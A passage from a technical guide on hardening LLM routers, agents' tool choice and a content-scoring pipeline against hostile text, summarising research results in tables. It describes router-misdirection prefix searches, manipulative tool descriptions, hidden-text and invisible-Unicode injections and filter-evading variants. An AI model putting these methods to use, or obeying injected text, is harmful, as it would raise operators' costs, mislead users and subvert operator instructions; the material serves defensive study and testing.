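The ranking experiments described earlier found that larger models were usually easier to hijack with injected instructions. The two results are compatible because an injected instruction works only if the model understands it, while an optimised string doesn't have to mean anything, so a model's better grasp of language doesn't help the attacker.

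The models were also trained differently, since the ranking models were mostly chat models, which developers train to follow instructions. Howe's classifiers began as plain text predictors and were then trained only to return a label, so that training didn't reward following instructions in the text they were judging. Third, the ranking researchers put less effort into their attacks, using the same fixed sentences on every model, so a small model could seem safe because it didn't understand them. A search adapts the text to each model, which removes that accidental protection.

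Howe and colleagues did find one test in which attack success fell steadily as model size increased. The attacks tried to make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful requests. These models had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each attacked example, which the researchers think explains the trend. On this account, size helps a model benefit from defensive training but is a poor substitute for it.

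When hostile text imitated relevance, the larger model in each family was misled less often by invented dates, and models that agreed more with human judges were less easily misled by copied query words. An operator who expects mainly disguised advertising therefore has some reason to pay for a larger model, but if the operator expects injected instructions, a larger model may be more likely to follow them.

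Adversarial training has better evidence behind it than changing the model's size, but it requires a model that the operator can retrain. An operator can attack a fine-tuned encoder overnight and retrain it the next day. Operators who rent a prompted model usually can't retrain it, so they have to compare the available models by attacking each one, using the exact version and prompt that they will deploy.

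## Misdirecting a router

Many routers are small trained classifiers, so the automated searches that find wording to get spam past a filter also work on them. Someone attacking a router wants a different model or tool to handle a request, sometimes only to make the operator pay more.

### How a router picks a model

Most research deals with routers that choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. The router estimates the chance that the expensive model would answer better, and the request goes to that model if the estimate reaches a cut-off. RouteLLM, a public set of routers that researchers often use in tests, makes this estimate in four ways. The times per request come from *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

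| Router | How it estimates the chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Compares the request's embedding with those of past requests for which people said which model answered better, and gives similar requests more weight | 8.00 s |
| Matrix factorisation | Combines an embedding of the request with an embedding of each model to predict how well each would answer, then compares the two predictions | 1.66 s |
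| BERT classifier | Gives probabilities for "expensive model wins", "tie" and "cheap model wins", and uses the first | 0.04 s |
| Small language model | Predicts a grade from 1 to 5 for the cheap model's answer, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | 0.21 s |

The last router estimates the chance that the expensive model would do better by subtracting the probability of a 4 or 5 from 1. If it gives a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, the cheap model will probably do well, and the estimate is 20%.

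Operators usually set the cut-off by budget, choosing the value that sends a certain share of sample requests to the expensive model. This works only if the sample resembles the live requests. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) chose cut-offs that sent half of ordinary chat questions to the expensive model. The same cut-offs sent about 98% of school maths and multiple-choice questions there, without any attack on the router.

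### What misrouting costs

If the expensive model costs c times as much as the cheap one and receives a share s of the requests, the average cost per request, in units of the cheap model's price, is:

Average cost = (1 − s) + s × c

If the expensive model costs 20 times as much per request as the cheaper one and receives 20% of requests, the average cost is 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 units, where one unit is the price of a request to the cheaper model. An attacker who forces every request to the expensive model raises the average to 20 units, about 4.2 times as much. If the attacker controls only a tenth of the requests, the average rises to 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.32 units, an increase of 32%.

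If a router normally sends a share s of requests to the better model, misdirection can multiply the bill by at most 1/s, which here is 5, however expensive that model is. With the 80-fold price gap between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra, sending every request to Astra would raise the average cost per request from 16.8 to 80 units, or 4.8 times. Operators who send few requests to the expensive model save the most by routing, but their bills can also grow by the largest factor.

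### Routers that pick a tool or handler

An intent router sorts requests by subject or purpose instead of difficulty. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compares two ways to do this. Both use the numbers that a language model computes while it reads a request. One trains a small classifier on labelled requests. The other, which needs no training, records the average and spread of those numbers for sample requests of each type, then gives a new request the label of the type it matches best.

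Across seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both methods distinguished maths, code and ordinary text almost perfectly. The trained classifiers did better on harder distinctions, such as Java against Python. The untrained method usually did better on requests that mixed several purposes or had been reworded to include misleading content. Those rewordings were not optimised by a search, so the result is little evidence of how either method would handle attacks that use optimised strings.

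A wrong intent label can do more harm than a wrong choice of model. If the router wrongly sends a complaint to a handler that can issue refunds, the operator may lose far more than the price of a few thousand tokens.

### One prefix for every request

Shafran and colleagues looked for a single string that, when placed in front of any request, would make the router send that request to the expensive model. Their search starts with a row of identical tokens. Each round tries 32 random replacements at one random position and keeps the version with the highest router score, for up to 100 rounds. The search doesn't include a request, so the attacker can run it once and reuse the result. On one graphics card, the search took about half an hour for the similarity router and less than ten minutes for each of the others.

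The researchers set each cut-off to send about half of the requests to the expensive model. The table shows what share of the requests meant for the cheap model moved to the expensive one, averaged over ten prefixes per router.

| Test questions | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Multiple-choice | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
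| School maths | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

No request moved the other way in these tests, so an attacker can add the prefix to everything without guessing which requests need it.

Plain instructions to treat a request as complex seldom changed the route, presumably because the developers had trained these routers only to return a score. A general language model that routes according to a written prompt may be more likely to obey them. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) lists such instructions as a crude but real threat to routers.

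A user gains from the attack only if the answers remain good. To keep costs down, Shafran and colleagues mostly used Llama 3.1 8B as the "expensive" model and a compressed version of Mixtral as the cheap one. With the prefix, the share of correct answers to maths questions rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router. Results on the other two question sets hardly changed, because the two models were about equally good at them. With GPT-4 as the expensive model, the maths score rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. The responses occasionally mentioned the jumbled characters at the start, but the answering model very rarely refused to answer.

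### Routers that the attacker can't inspect

This search needs the router's score, which an outsider usually can't see. Shafran and colleagues therefore made prefixes on one router and tried them on the others. On multiple-choice questions, the prefixes moved between 16% and 82% of the cheap model's requests away from it, averaging 57% over the 12 combinations. The worst result came from prefixes made for the BERT classifier and used on the matrix-factorisation router.

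The researchers also tried 40 of these prefixes on commercial routing services, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Sent to the expensive model before the attack | Moved up by the prefixes | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% | 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All or none, depending on the prefix | More than 8 times when all moved |

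NotDiamond resisted best, but it already sent 82% of requests to the expensive model, so by the formula above its customers' bills could grow by at most 22%. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 prefixes worked, so an attacker who picked five at random would have had a 74% chance of including at least one that worked. These services have probably changed their routers since the tests in late 2024. Route to Rome, an attack presented at the ACL conference in 2026, also targets routers that the attacker can't inspect.

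### Pushing requests up and down

Zhang and colleagues tested the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the expensive model and Mixtral as the cheap one. Besides raising costs, they tried to lower answer quality by sending difficult requests to the cheap model. They also describe a third aim, safety bypass, in which the attacker steers a harmful request to the model least likely to refuse it.

They compared Shafran and colleagues' search with a method that produces readable prefixes, in which GPT-4o summarises what requests with high router scores have in common and writes an introduction with those features. The table gives the share of school maths questions that each prefix moved in the intended direction.

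| Router | Up, searched prefix | Up, readable prefix | Down, searched prefix | Down, readable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| BERT | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Small language model | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues say the readable method needs no access to the router. In their tests, however, they used the same four routers to choose the requests that GPT-4o summarised, so an attacker without that access might do worse.

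Moving requests down to the cheap model is harder, probably because strange text makes almost any request look more complex. On the other two question sets, the searched prefixes meant to make the small language model send more requests to the cheap model instead cut its share from 50% to 32.5% and 42.9%. The attack did work on the matrix-factorisation system, whose maths score fell from 38% to 15%.

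The upward attack raised the similarity router's estimates by only 1.6 percentage points on average, yet 90% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model changed route. The estimates must lie very close together, so a small increase moves most of them past the cut-off. An operator can check for this weakness by plotting a day's estimates. Widely spread estimates don't guarantee safety, though, since the same attack raised the matrix-factorisation router's estimates by 87 points.

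*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that trained neural routers are more vulnerable to hostile strings than similarity routers with no trained parameters. The results above support this only weakly. In the two tables of success rates by router, the similarity router was usually harder to mislead than the BERT classifier, but prefixes found by searching on the similarity router itself still sent about 90% or more of the cheap model's requests to the expensive one. The similarity router did worse on multiple-choice questions with prefixes that Shafran and colleagues made on other routers, which moved 53–82% of its requests, compared with 44–56% for the BERT classifier.

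### A filter in front of the router

A perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text, stops the simplest prefixes. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, it caught 97% of the altered requests and wrongly flagged 3% of the unaltered ones. They then changed the search to prefer prefixes with ordinary perplexity, and the same filter caught none. The new prefixes still rerouted between 51% and 100% of the requests that would have gone to the cheap model. Taking a majority vote of the four routers doesn't help either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded.

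Zhang and colleagues built a filter, RerouteGuard, that compares embeddings. They trained a small encoder on pairs of requests to predict whether both belong to the same class, normal or attacked. The training also pulls the embeddings of each class together and pushes the two classes apart. In use, the filter pairs each new request with four known normal ones and blocks it if at least three of the pairs look mismatched. This takes 0.009 seconds.

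The filter classified at least 99% of requests correctly on each of the four question sets, and no attack got past it in the main test. A version trained to judge single requests instead of pairs flagged more than 85% of the honest multiple-choice and maths questions, probably because its training data contained only open-ended questions.

The filter may work less well in practice for two reasons. First, the test prefixes were new, but they came from the same three methods as the training prefixes, so the filter was tested only on familiar types of attack. Second, honest requests far outnumber attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are attacks and the filter catches them all. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it would also block about 250 honest requests, so about seven in ten blocked requests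 would be honest.

*Securing Agentic AI* criticises filters of this type for lacking tests against adaptive attackers. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test. An attacker with full access to the filter succeeded 26–32% of the time, depending on the router. An attacker who could see only the router's and filter's scores never succeeded, but a more careful search might do better. The search checked how suspicious the prefix looked by itself, not together with a request, and used only one setting for balancing misdirecting the router against evading the filter.

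In the earlier example, suppose every request carries such a prefix, 30% get through to the expensive model, and the software sends the blocked ones to the cheap model. The average cost is then 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 = 6.7 units, which is well below 20 but still 40% above normal. If anyone can download the filter, every attacker has this access.

### The user and the third party

A user who manipulates the router writes the whole request and wants a better answer than the price covers. In what Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage, an application charges a flat fee that covers mostly cheap answers, and the user gets expensive ones. The operator can see who sends the requests, so it can look for accounts whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often, or give each account its own routing cut-off. But some of these accounts will belong to users with difficult questions, and an attacker can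 spread requests over many accounts.

A user who misdirects a router may also affect its future versions, because some operators retrain it on records of which model handled past requests well. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that an attacker who sends many requests and observes the routes might bias that training.

A third party can misdirect a router by getting text into someone else's request. Suppose a customer forwards a supplier's email and asks for a summary. If the router reads the email along with the customer's sentence, wording in the email can change the route, and the customer has no reason to suspect it. Shafran and colleagues leave this indirect attack to future work, and their success rates don't apply to it directly. The supplier's text would come after the customer's sentence, and their prefixes worked less well at the end of a request.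 Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts requests on the way to the router, but someone in that position could usually do more serious harm than raising a bill.

An operator can prevent this by routing on trusted text only. *ROPE* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) in which the router reads only trusted input. Third-party wording therefore can't change the router's output, although it can still influence which tools the agent tries to call. For the forwarded email, the router would receive only "summarise this" and couldn't distinguish a two-line email from a forty-page contract. Software could give it the email's length without the text.

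### Tool descriptions that win the choice

An agent that picks one of several tools acts as a router and often relies on text that third parties wrote. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, the model receives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts, all of which the tool's developer writes.

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. Each model got a task and two tools that did exactly the same thing, one of them with an edited description. Each test ran with the tools listed in both orders. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. A model could call both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

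| Change to the description | GPT-4.1, edited | GPT-4.1, original | Qwen2.5 7B, edited | Qwen2.5 7B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool, with a request to use it | 78% | 11% | 67% | 9% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 80% | 19% | 48% | 27% |
| Example of use | 47% | 42% | 47% | 29% |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 55% | 42% | 39% | 37% |
| Longer text | 49% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
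| Several of these together | 76% | 6% | 70% | 6% |

The first edit is close to an instruction. The claim of active maintenance only imitates a sign of quality, but it worked almost as well on GPT-4.1. Famous names had little effect on the small Qwen model. Reasoning did not protect the one reasoning model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, which used the tool that claimed to be best in 87% of cases and the original in none. Combining several claims worked much less well on o4-mini, which then used the edited tool in 45% of cases and the original in 38%.

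The order of the tools also had a large effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, while Qwen2.5 7B never used the second. A developer whose tool is listed first therefore has an advantage without editing anything, and an operator can remove that advantage by shuffling the list for each request.

These tests favour the attacker because both tools were equally suitable, so nothing about the task counted against choosing the edited one. They show that a vendor can take business from an equivalent competitor, but not that promotional claims could get a calendar tool chosen for a payment task.

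Other work considers malicious tools, not just overpraised ones. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) describes tools with descriptions crafted so that agents choose them under normal instructions. These descriptions contain no injected command for a prompt filter to find. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), the attacker publishes a tool on an open platform with a document written to make agents prefer it for tasks the attacker has chosen. The paper also notes that a tool's description can change after an agent has approved the tool, so a single review before installation isn't enough.

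Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, because nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving models records of how each tool has performed. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) applies this idea to choosing among agents. Its router multiplies the embedding of the request by weights learned from earlier tests of each agent, and sends the request to the agent with the highest score. The router doesn't use the descriptions, so false praise in them has no effect. But it can't score an agent that hasn't been tested, and whoever writes the request still controls the embedding.

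## Hardening the input, the model and the pipeline

Unlike a router that ignores tool descriptions, the digest has to evaluate text written by strangers, so its operator must combine several defences, each of which stops some hostile items and misses others. Cleaning the text is the easiest first step because it requires no change to the model.

### Scoring what the reader would see

A web page can contain text that never appears on the screen. Rijo lists white letters on a white background, comments in the page's code, elements positioned off the screen and characters with no visible shape.

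Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested how AI assistants handle text hidden from human readers. Howard made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge, but one also contained text that only software could read: a sixth problem, a request that any AI identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each received both files in separate sessions and had to prepare a complete answer sheet. Neither assistant reproduced the film's phrase, complied with the signing request or visibly answered the question about its identity. But both solved the sixth problem and noted that it was missing from the printed page. Codex also stated that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions.

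The test ran each assistant only once per file, so it can't give a failure rate. It does suggest that a model trained to resist commands may still let through text that looks like part of the document. The assistants did the extra problem because it looked like part of the quiz. A hidden paragraph about the running costs of heat pumps would likewise look like part of an advertisement, and a scoring model would probably count it as relevant.

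The digest's software can avoid this by opening each page in a browser and keeping only text that a person could read. It can get the size, colour and position of every element from the browser, then drop text that has a font size of zero or is outside the page. Accessibility guidelines define a contrast ratio from 1, for text in the colour of its background, to 21, for black on white. A rule that drops everything below 1.2 would remove white on white but keep pale grey captions, which have a ratio of about 1.6. If each page takes two seconds to open, 2,000 pages take a little over an hour on one machine.

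Such a rule sometimes removes legitimate text, such as image descriptions for blind readers or answers that appear when a visitor clicks. It also doesn't catch a visible advertisement that imitates a diary. Reading a screenshot instead of the file isn't completely safe either. Rijo reports that the security team at Brave, a browser company, passed instructions to an AI agent through a screenshot alone.

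### Normalising characters

Rules about fonts miss characters that are invisible in every font. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes two ways to write a message with them. One uses two invisible characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, so a message of 12 characters becomes 96 invisible ones. The other uses a block of Unicode that contains an invisible copy of the English alphabet. Language models receive these invisible letters as distinct tokens, and several leading models follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

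Normalising converts text to a standard form before it reaches the model. Unicode's compatibility form turns full-width letters into ordinary ones but leaves most invisible characters and Cyrillic look-alikes unchanged, so the software needs additional rules. It can delete invisible characters, and it can replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian text alone. For deletion characters, which got the most spam past the BERT filter described earlier, the software also has to remove the letter before each one to match what appears on screen.

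Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Persian text needs one of them to display many words correctly, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain letters from the invisible alphabet. The software should therefore remove these characters only from the copy that goes to the model and show readers the original.

Cleaning also removes evidence, since strange spelling can be a sign of spam. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the raw and normalised text together and logging every character that normalisation removes or replaces. The operator can also use the number of logged characters as a signal, since there is rarely a good reason for an English forum post to contain 96 invisible characters.

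### Capping the length

A length cap limits how much processing one item can require and how much text an attacker can inject. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) compared injected texts that ranged from about 12 tokens for a simple command to 400 for one that leads the model gradually from the item's subject to the attacker's request. With a cap of 500 tokens, the longest would leave room for an advertisement of only about 75 words. The short commands would fit under any practical cap.

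A cap on item length also lets an attacker hide a sales pitch after the cut, so the operator can instead split long items into pieces and average the scores. Each piece needs its own copy of the 600-token instructions, so a 2,000-token item split into four pieces uses 4,400 input tokens, compared with 2,600 in one call.

An operator can also place a filter model here, such as PromptArmor for injected commands or RerouteGuard for strings aimed at a router, but neither targets text written to look relevant.

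### Marking the untrusted text

A prompt can mark which of its text came from an untrusted source, a technique that Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft call spotlighting. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), they tested three versions on 1,000 invented documents, each containing a command to reply with a single keyword. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which followed the command 50–60% of the time without a defence. A warning in the prompt alone made almost no difference.

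| Version | Change to the item | Attacks that still succeeded | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | A marker before and after it | About half as many as before | Not reported |
| Datamarking | A special character in place of every space | 3.1% for summaries, 8.0% for questions | None on four benchmarks |
| Encoding | The whole text in a code such as base64 | 0.0% for summaries, 1.8% for questions | Much worse answers |

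GPT-4 could work with encoded text, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding it, so encoding is a poor choice for a small model. Delimiters are easy to defeat because an attacker who knows the marker can type it into the item and appear to end the untrusted part. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend at least datamarking, with a character that the software first removes from the incoming text. In the digest, putting a marker between the words of the homeowner's 300-word post could add up to 300 tokens. If every item grew that much, the nightly bill with GPT-6 Luna would rise from $0.21 to $0.27. The markers may also shift the scores, so the operator should fit the cut-off again.

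These results are for 2023 models and one simple command. Google later tested a version in its Gemini models that inserted a special token into emails after every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the method worked mainly by breaking up the wording that triggers the model, and would probably do badly against attacks in some languages. If so, the marks do little to teach the model whose text it is reading. In *MINE* (2026), attacks on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 92–100% of the time when the defence was spotlighting with delimiters, compared with 98–100% with no defence. Placing the instructions both before and after the text lowered the rates to 66–85%, but the models then answered the real question correctly far less often.

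### Training the model to ignore instructions in the data

An operator who runs the model can train it to treat the instructions and the data in a prompt differently. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts them in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that resembles those tokens. It then fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks, some of which have an extra instruction in the data section that the training answer ignores. With Llama and Mistral models, fewer than 2% of hand-written attacks succeeded after this training. GCG, the white-box search described earlier, still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama, down from 97%.

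Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that StruQ's training has a gap, because the model sees the answer it should give but never the one it should avoid. SecAlign supplies both. Suppose the task is to write a recipe, the data is "omelette", and the software has inserted a question about the history of yoga. The recipe is the wanted answer and the history of yoga the unwanted one. The training reduces this loss:

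Loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × (W − U)))

W is the change in the natural logarithm of the wanted answer's probability since training began. U is the same change for the unwanted answer, and β is 0.1. Before training, W and U are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the wanted answer stays as likely as before and U falls to −20, the loss drops to 0.13.

The method needs no human labelling, since software can build the training examples by pasting one task into another. SecAlign's training ran on four data-centre graphics cards, changed less than 0.5% of the model's parameters and does not raise the cost of later calls.

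SecAlign always put the extra instruction at the end of the data during training, which taught larger models a shortcut. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that a 70-billion-parameter model had learned to ignore the last instruction, even when the user had written it. Their version puts about half of the extra instructions at the start and uses the model's own earlier answers as training labels. Qwen3 4B stayed about as useful after this training, with its score on a standard knowledge test going from 70.7% to 70.6%.

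*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) also varies where the hostile text arrives. One attack succeeded 18% of the time as a follow-up message but 53% of the time inside a retrieved document, so a model's vulnerability can depend on where the text appears. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Attack | No training | StruQ | SecAlign | Later method |
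|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Text in a retrieved document | 65.5% | Not tested | Not tested | 6.1% (TRACER) |
| Qwen3 4B | Hand-written | 100% | Not tested | Not tested | 1.0% (Meta-SecAlign) |
| Mistral 7B | Strongest of three optimised attacks | 89% | 27% | 1% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | Strongest of three optimised attacks | 97% | 45% | 8% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 87.0% | Not tested | 28.8% | 20.7% (Meta-SecAlign) |
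| Llama 3.3 70B | GCG | 98.1% | Not tested | 53.8% | 47.1% (Meta-SecAlign) |

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the low attack success rates for StruQ and SecAlign come mainly from tests with one injected request, to print a particular word. With other requests, the paper's GCG results differed significantly from the published ones. Attackers who adapt their text to a defence of this kind generally succeed much more often than its first published tests suggest.

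An operator could download the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model and use it without doing any training. The software must send each item in the prompt's section for untrusted data. If it pastes the item into the same message as the instructions, as the digest's software does, the model's training can't help. An operator with a fine-tuned encoder can use adversarial training instead. The Flan-T5 models resisted injected instructions without any special training.

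### What the training costs and misses

A model can resist an injected command by treating it as data or by skipping it, and ordinary attack tests don't distinguish the two. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test that does. In one example, a model has to list the universities in a text, and the researchers have inserted a question about which state Stanford is in. A hijacked model answers "California". A model that treats the question as data includes Stanford in its list, and a model that skips the question leaves Stanford out.

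After SecAlign training, the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B avoided carrying out the inserted text rose from 50.9% to 99.3%, but the share in which it didn't skip the text fell from 92.3% to 73.9%. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did well on both measures.

This matters for the digest because practical posts are full of commands. If the homeowner writes "set the flow temperature as low as you can", a defended model might skip the most useful sentence in the post. Evidence from Meta-SecAlign is more encouraging. When asked to reword commands without carrying them out, the trained 70-billion-parameter model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the untrained one. Both results can be true, since a model may obey far fewer commands and still drop more text. An operator can check by comparing the scores of practical posts before and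 after the change.

The training also misses text that never asks for a different task. Liu and colleagues wrote suffixes that present invented rules for the operator's own task, such as a rule that only emails with active links count as spam, and then apply those rules to justify the wrong label. Against models with StruQ training, this reversed 47–59% of correct verdicts on spam, toxic comments and film reviews. Against SecAlign, it reversed 15% for toxic comments and 55% for spam, while the 400-token gradual attack reversed 85% for spam. The models paid less attention to the operator's instructions during these attacks, so an operator with access to a model's internals could use that drop as a warning sign.

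Operators who rent a model can choose a resistant one, and even a cheap model can be fairly resistant. *OI-Bench* (2026) inserted misleading directives into the options given to models. Depending on the wording, the directives misled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2–3% of cases on a tool-choice task, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 5–26% and Qwen3 8B in 6–21%. Letting the model reason also helps. In tests by Hermon and colleagues, low, medium and high reasoning raised resistance by an average of 6, 9 and 13 percentage points and barely changed how much text the models skipped. For the digest, that gain has to be weighed against the worse rankings that reasoning models produced in the experiments described earlier.

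### Fixed labels and an isolated scorer

If the software accepts only a whole number from 0 to 4, a hostile item can't use the scorer to put a link or a message into the digest. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a separate model call for each untrusted document, where the call has no access to tools and can return only a restricted answer. Ordinary code then combines the answers, so, as in pointwise scoring, one item can't lower another's score.

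*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses a related design. One model plans the work from trusted text, and another model, which has no tools, answers questions about the untrusted text. An injection can only change the answers and can't add a tool call to the plan.

The digest's attackers, however, want to change the answer itself, and the software accepts any permitted label, even a wrong one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of error in their example of an assistant that collects invoices, because an attacker who tricks it into accepting a false invoice could have sent a real one instead. This argument is less reassuring for the digest, because a boiler company could earn a place honestly only by writing something the reader wants, and a false label gets it in without doing that.

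The refund handler behind a router should also confirm in ordinary code that the order exists and that the amount is within a limit, whatever label the router gave the request.

Restricting the scorer has few drawbacks. The operator loses written explanations, which help with debugging, and needs a separate call if the digest shows summaries. A hostile author can influence a summary too, so the software should remove any links from it. The scorer also shouldn't receive private information. If the prompt mentions a reader's illness, a hostile author could add an instruction to score an item highly only for readers with that illness, and anyone who clicked the item's link would reveal the diagnosis. A description of topics without personal details avoids this.

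### Signals the author can't write

An attacker can rewrite an item in minutes but can't easily change an account's age or how readers responded to its earlier posts. X's ranker relies only on this kind of information, and Sublime's email filter considers whether a sender has written before. The digest can combine such information with the model's score using the base-rate rule from the calibration section.

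Suppose one post in 50 is relevant overall, but only one in 200 from accounts less than a month old. A post from a new account has a text score of 0.9, so its odds of being relevant are 9 to 1. The software multiplies those odds by (1/199) / (1/49) = 0.25, which gives odds of 2.2 to 1 and a probability of 69%. If one post in ten on the homeowner's forum is relevant, the same adjustment raises a text score of 0.5 to 84% there.

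An injection breaks the assumptions behind this rule. If it pushes the text score of the new account's post to 0.999, the result is still 99.6%. The software can cap the text score at 0.95, which limits the new account to 82%, but this makes the order of the best items less precise.

The main drawback of relying on account history is that it disadvantages honest newcomers. Attackers can also buy old accounts or take them over. Signals that take a long time or a lot of money to build up are more useful than ones an attacker can produce quickly, such as fake likes.

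### Limiting what one author can win

A limit of one place per author reduces the hostile items in the digest from six to one if all six that pass the cut-off come from the same account. The reader then gets about 18 relevant posts instead of 13.8. The limit works even if the model misjudges every hostile item, but it also restricts a prolific expert to one place a night.

An attacker can get round the limit by using several accounts. But most advertisements have to send the reader somewhere, so the software can also limit how many items link to the same website. It would have to make exceptions for newspapers and other sites that many honest people link to.

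The operator can also reserve some places for a random draw from the items that pass the cut-off but rank too low to be included. If two of the 20 places work this way, then on a night when 67 hostile items would otherwise fill the digest, those two would almost always go to honest posts, about half of them relevant. On a night without an attack, the reader would get roughly 18 relevant posts instead of 19.3. The draw also gives good posts that the model underrates a chance to appear. It doesn't remove a hostile item that ranks near the top, so it protects against a flood better than against a single successful item.

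### A second scorer

The last defence is to use a different model to rescore the items that pass, and keep only those that pass both times. On the example night, about 81 of the 2,000 items pass the first model. Rescoring them with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $0.68, compared with $16.80 for scoring all 2,000 with Astra.

Suppose each model alone lets through 30% of the hostile items, or 6 of the 20. If their failures are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% pass both models, or 1.8 items. But the same text may well fool both. If 80% of the items that fool the first model also fool the second, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% pass both, or 4.8 items, so the second model removes only 1.2 of the 6 that the first let through.

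Models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

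Those errors occurred without an attack. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) measured how often attacks that worked on one text-grading model also worked on another. The rate was 50.5–62.6% between open models and 22.4–35.2% from open models to leading commercial ones. The table applies these rates to the digest, assuming that the first model is open and lets 30% of hostile items through.

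| Second scorer | Share of the first model's failures that also fool it | Hostile items that pass both, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, lets 30% through | 30% | 1.8 |
| Leading commercial model | 22–35% | 1.3–2.1 |
| Another open model | 51–63% | 3.0–3.8 |
| Similar model, invented figure | 80% | 4.8 |

A more resistant model from another company is therefore the better choice. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions injected into documents succeeded 84–90% of the time against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a third model may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), attacks still succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three.

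The overlap also depends on the kind of attack. An embedding with a linear classifier doesn't follow instructions, so as a second scorer it would probably stop many injected commands that fool a chat model. It would help less against relevance imitation, which transferred well between cross-encoders in the experiments described earlier. An attacker who knows about both models can also test each draft against both.

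Taking the lower of the two scores can block an attack that averaging would let through. If an injected command gets 100 from one model and 45 from the other, the average of 72.5 passes the cut-off of 70, but the lower score fails. Taking the lower score also rejects some relevant posts. If the second model independently passes 90% of the 36 relevant posts that passed the first, about 32 remain, still more than enough to fill 20 places.

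## Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards

Even with several of these defences in place, an operator doesn't know how many hostile items will get through, because the published success rates come from other models, prompts and kinds of text. The operator has to measure the rate on the finished system before launch, and keep measuring it afterwards because hostile authors will change their text.

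### Start with clean items

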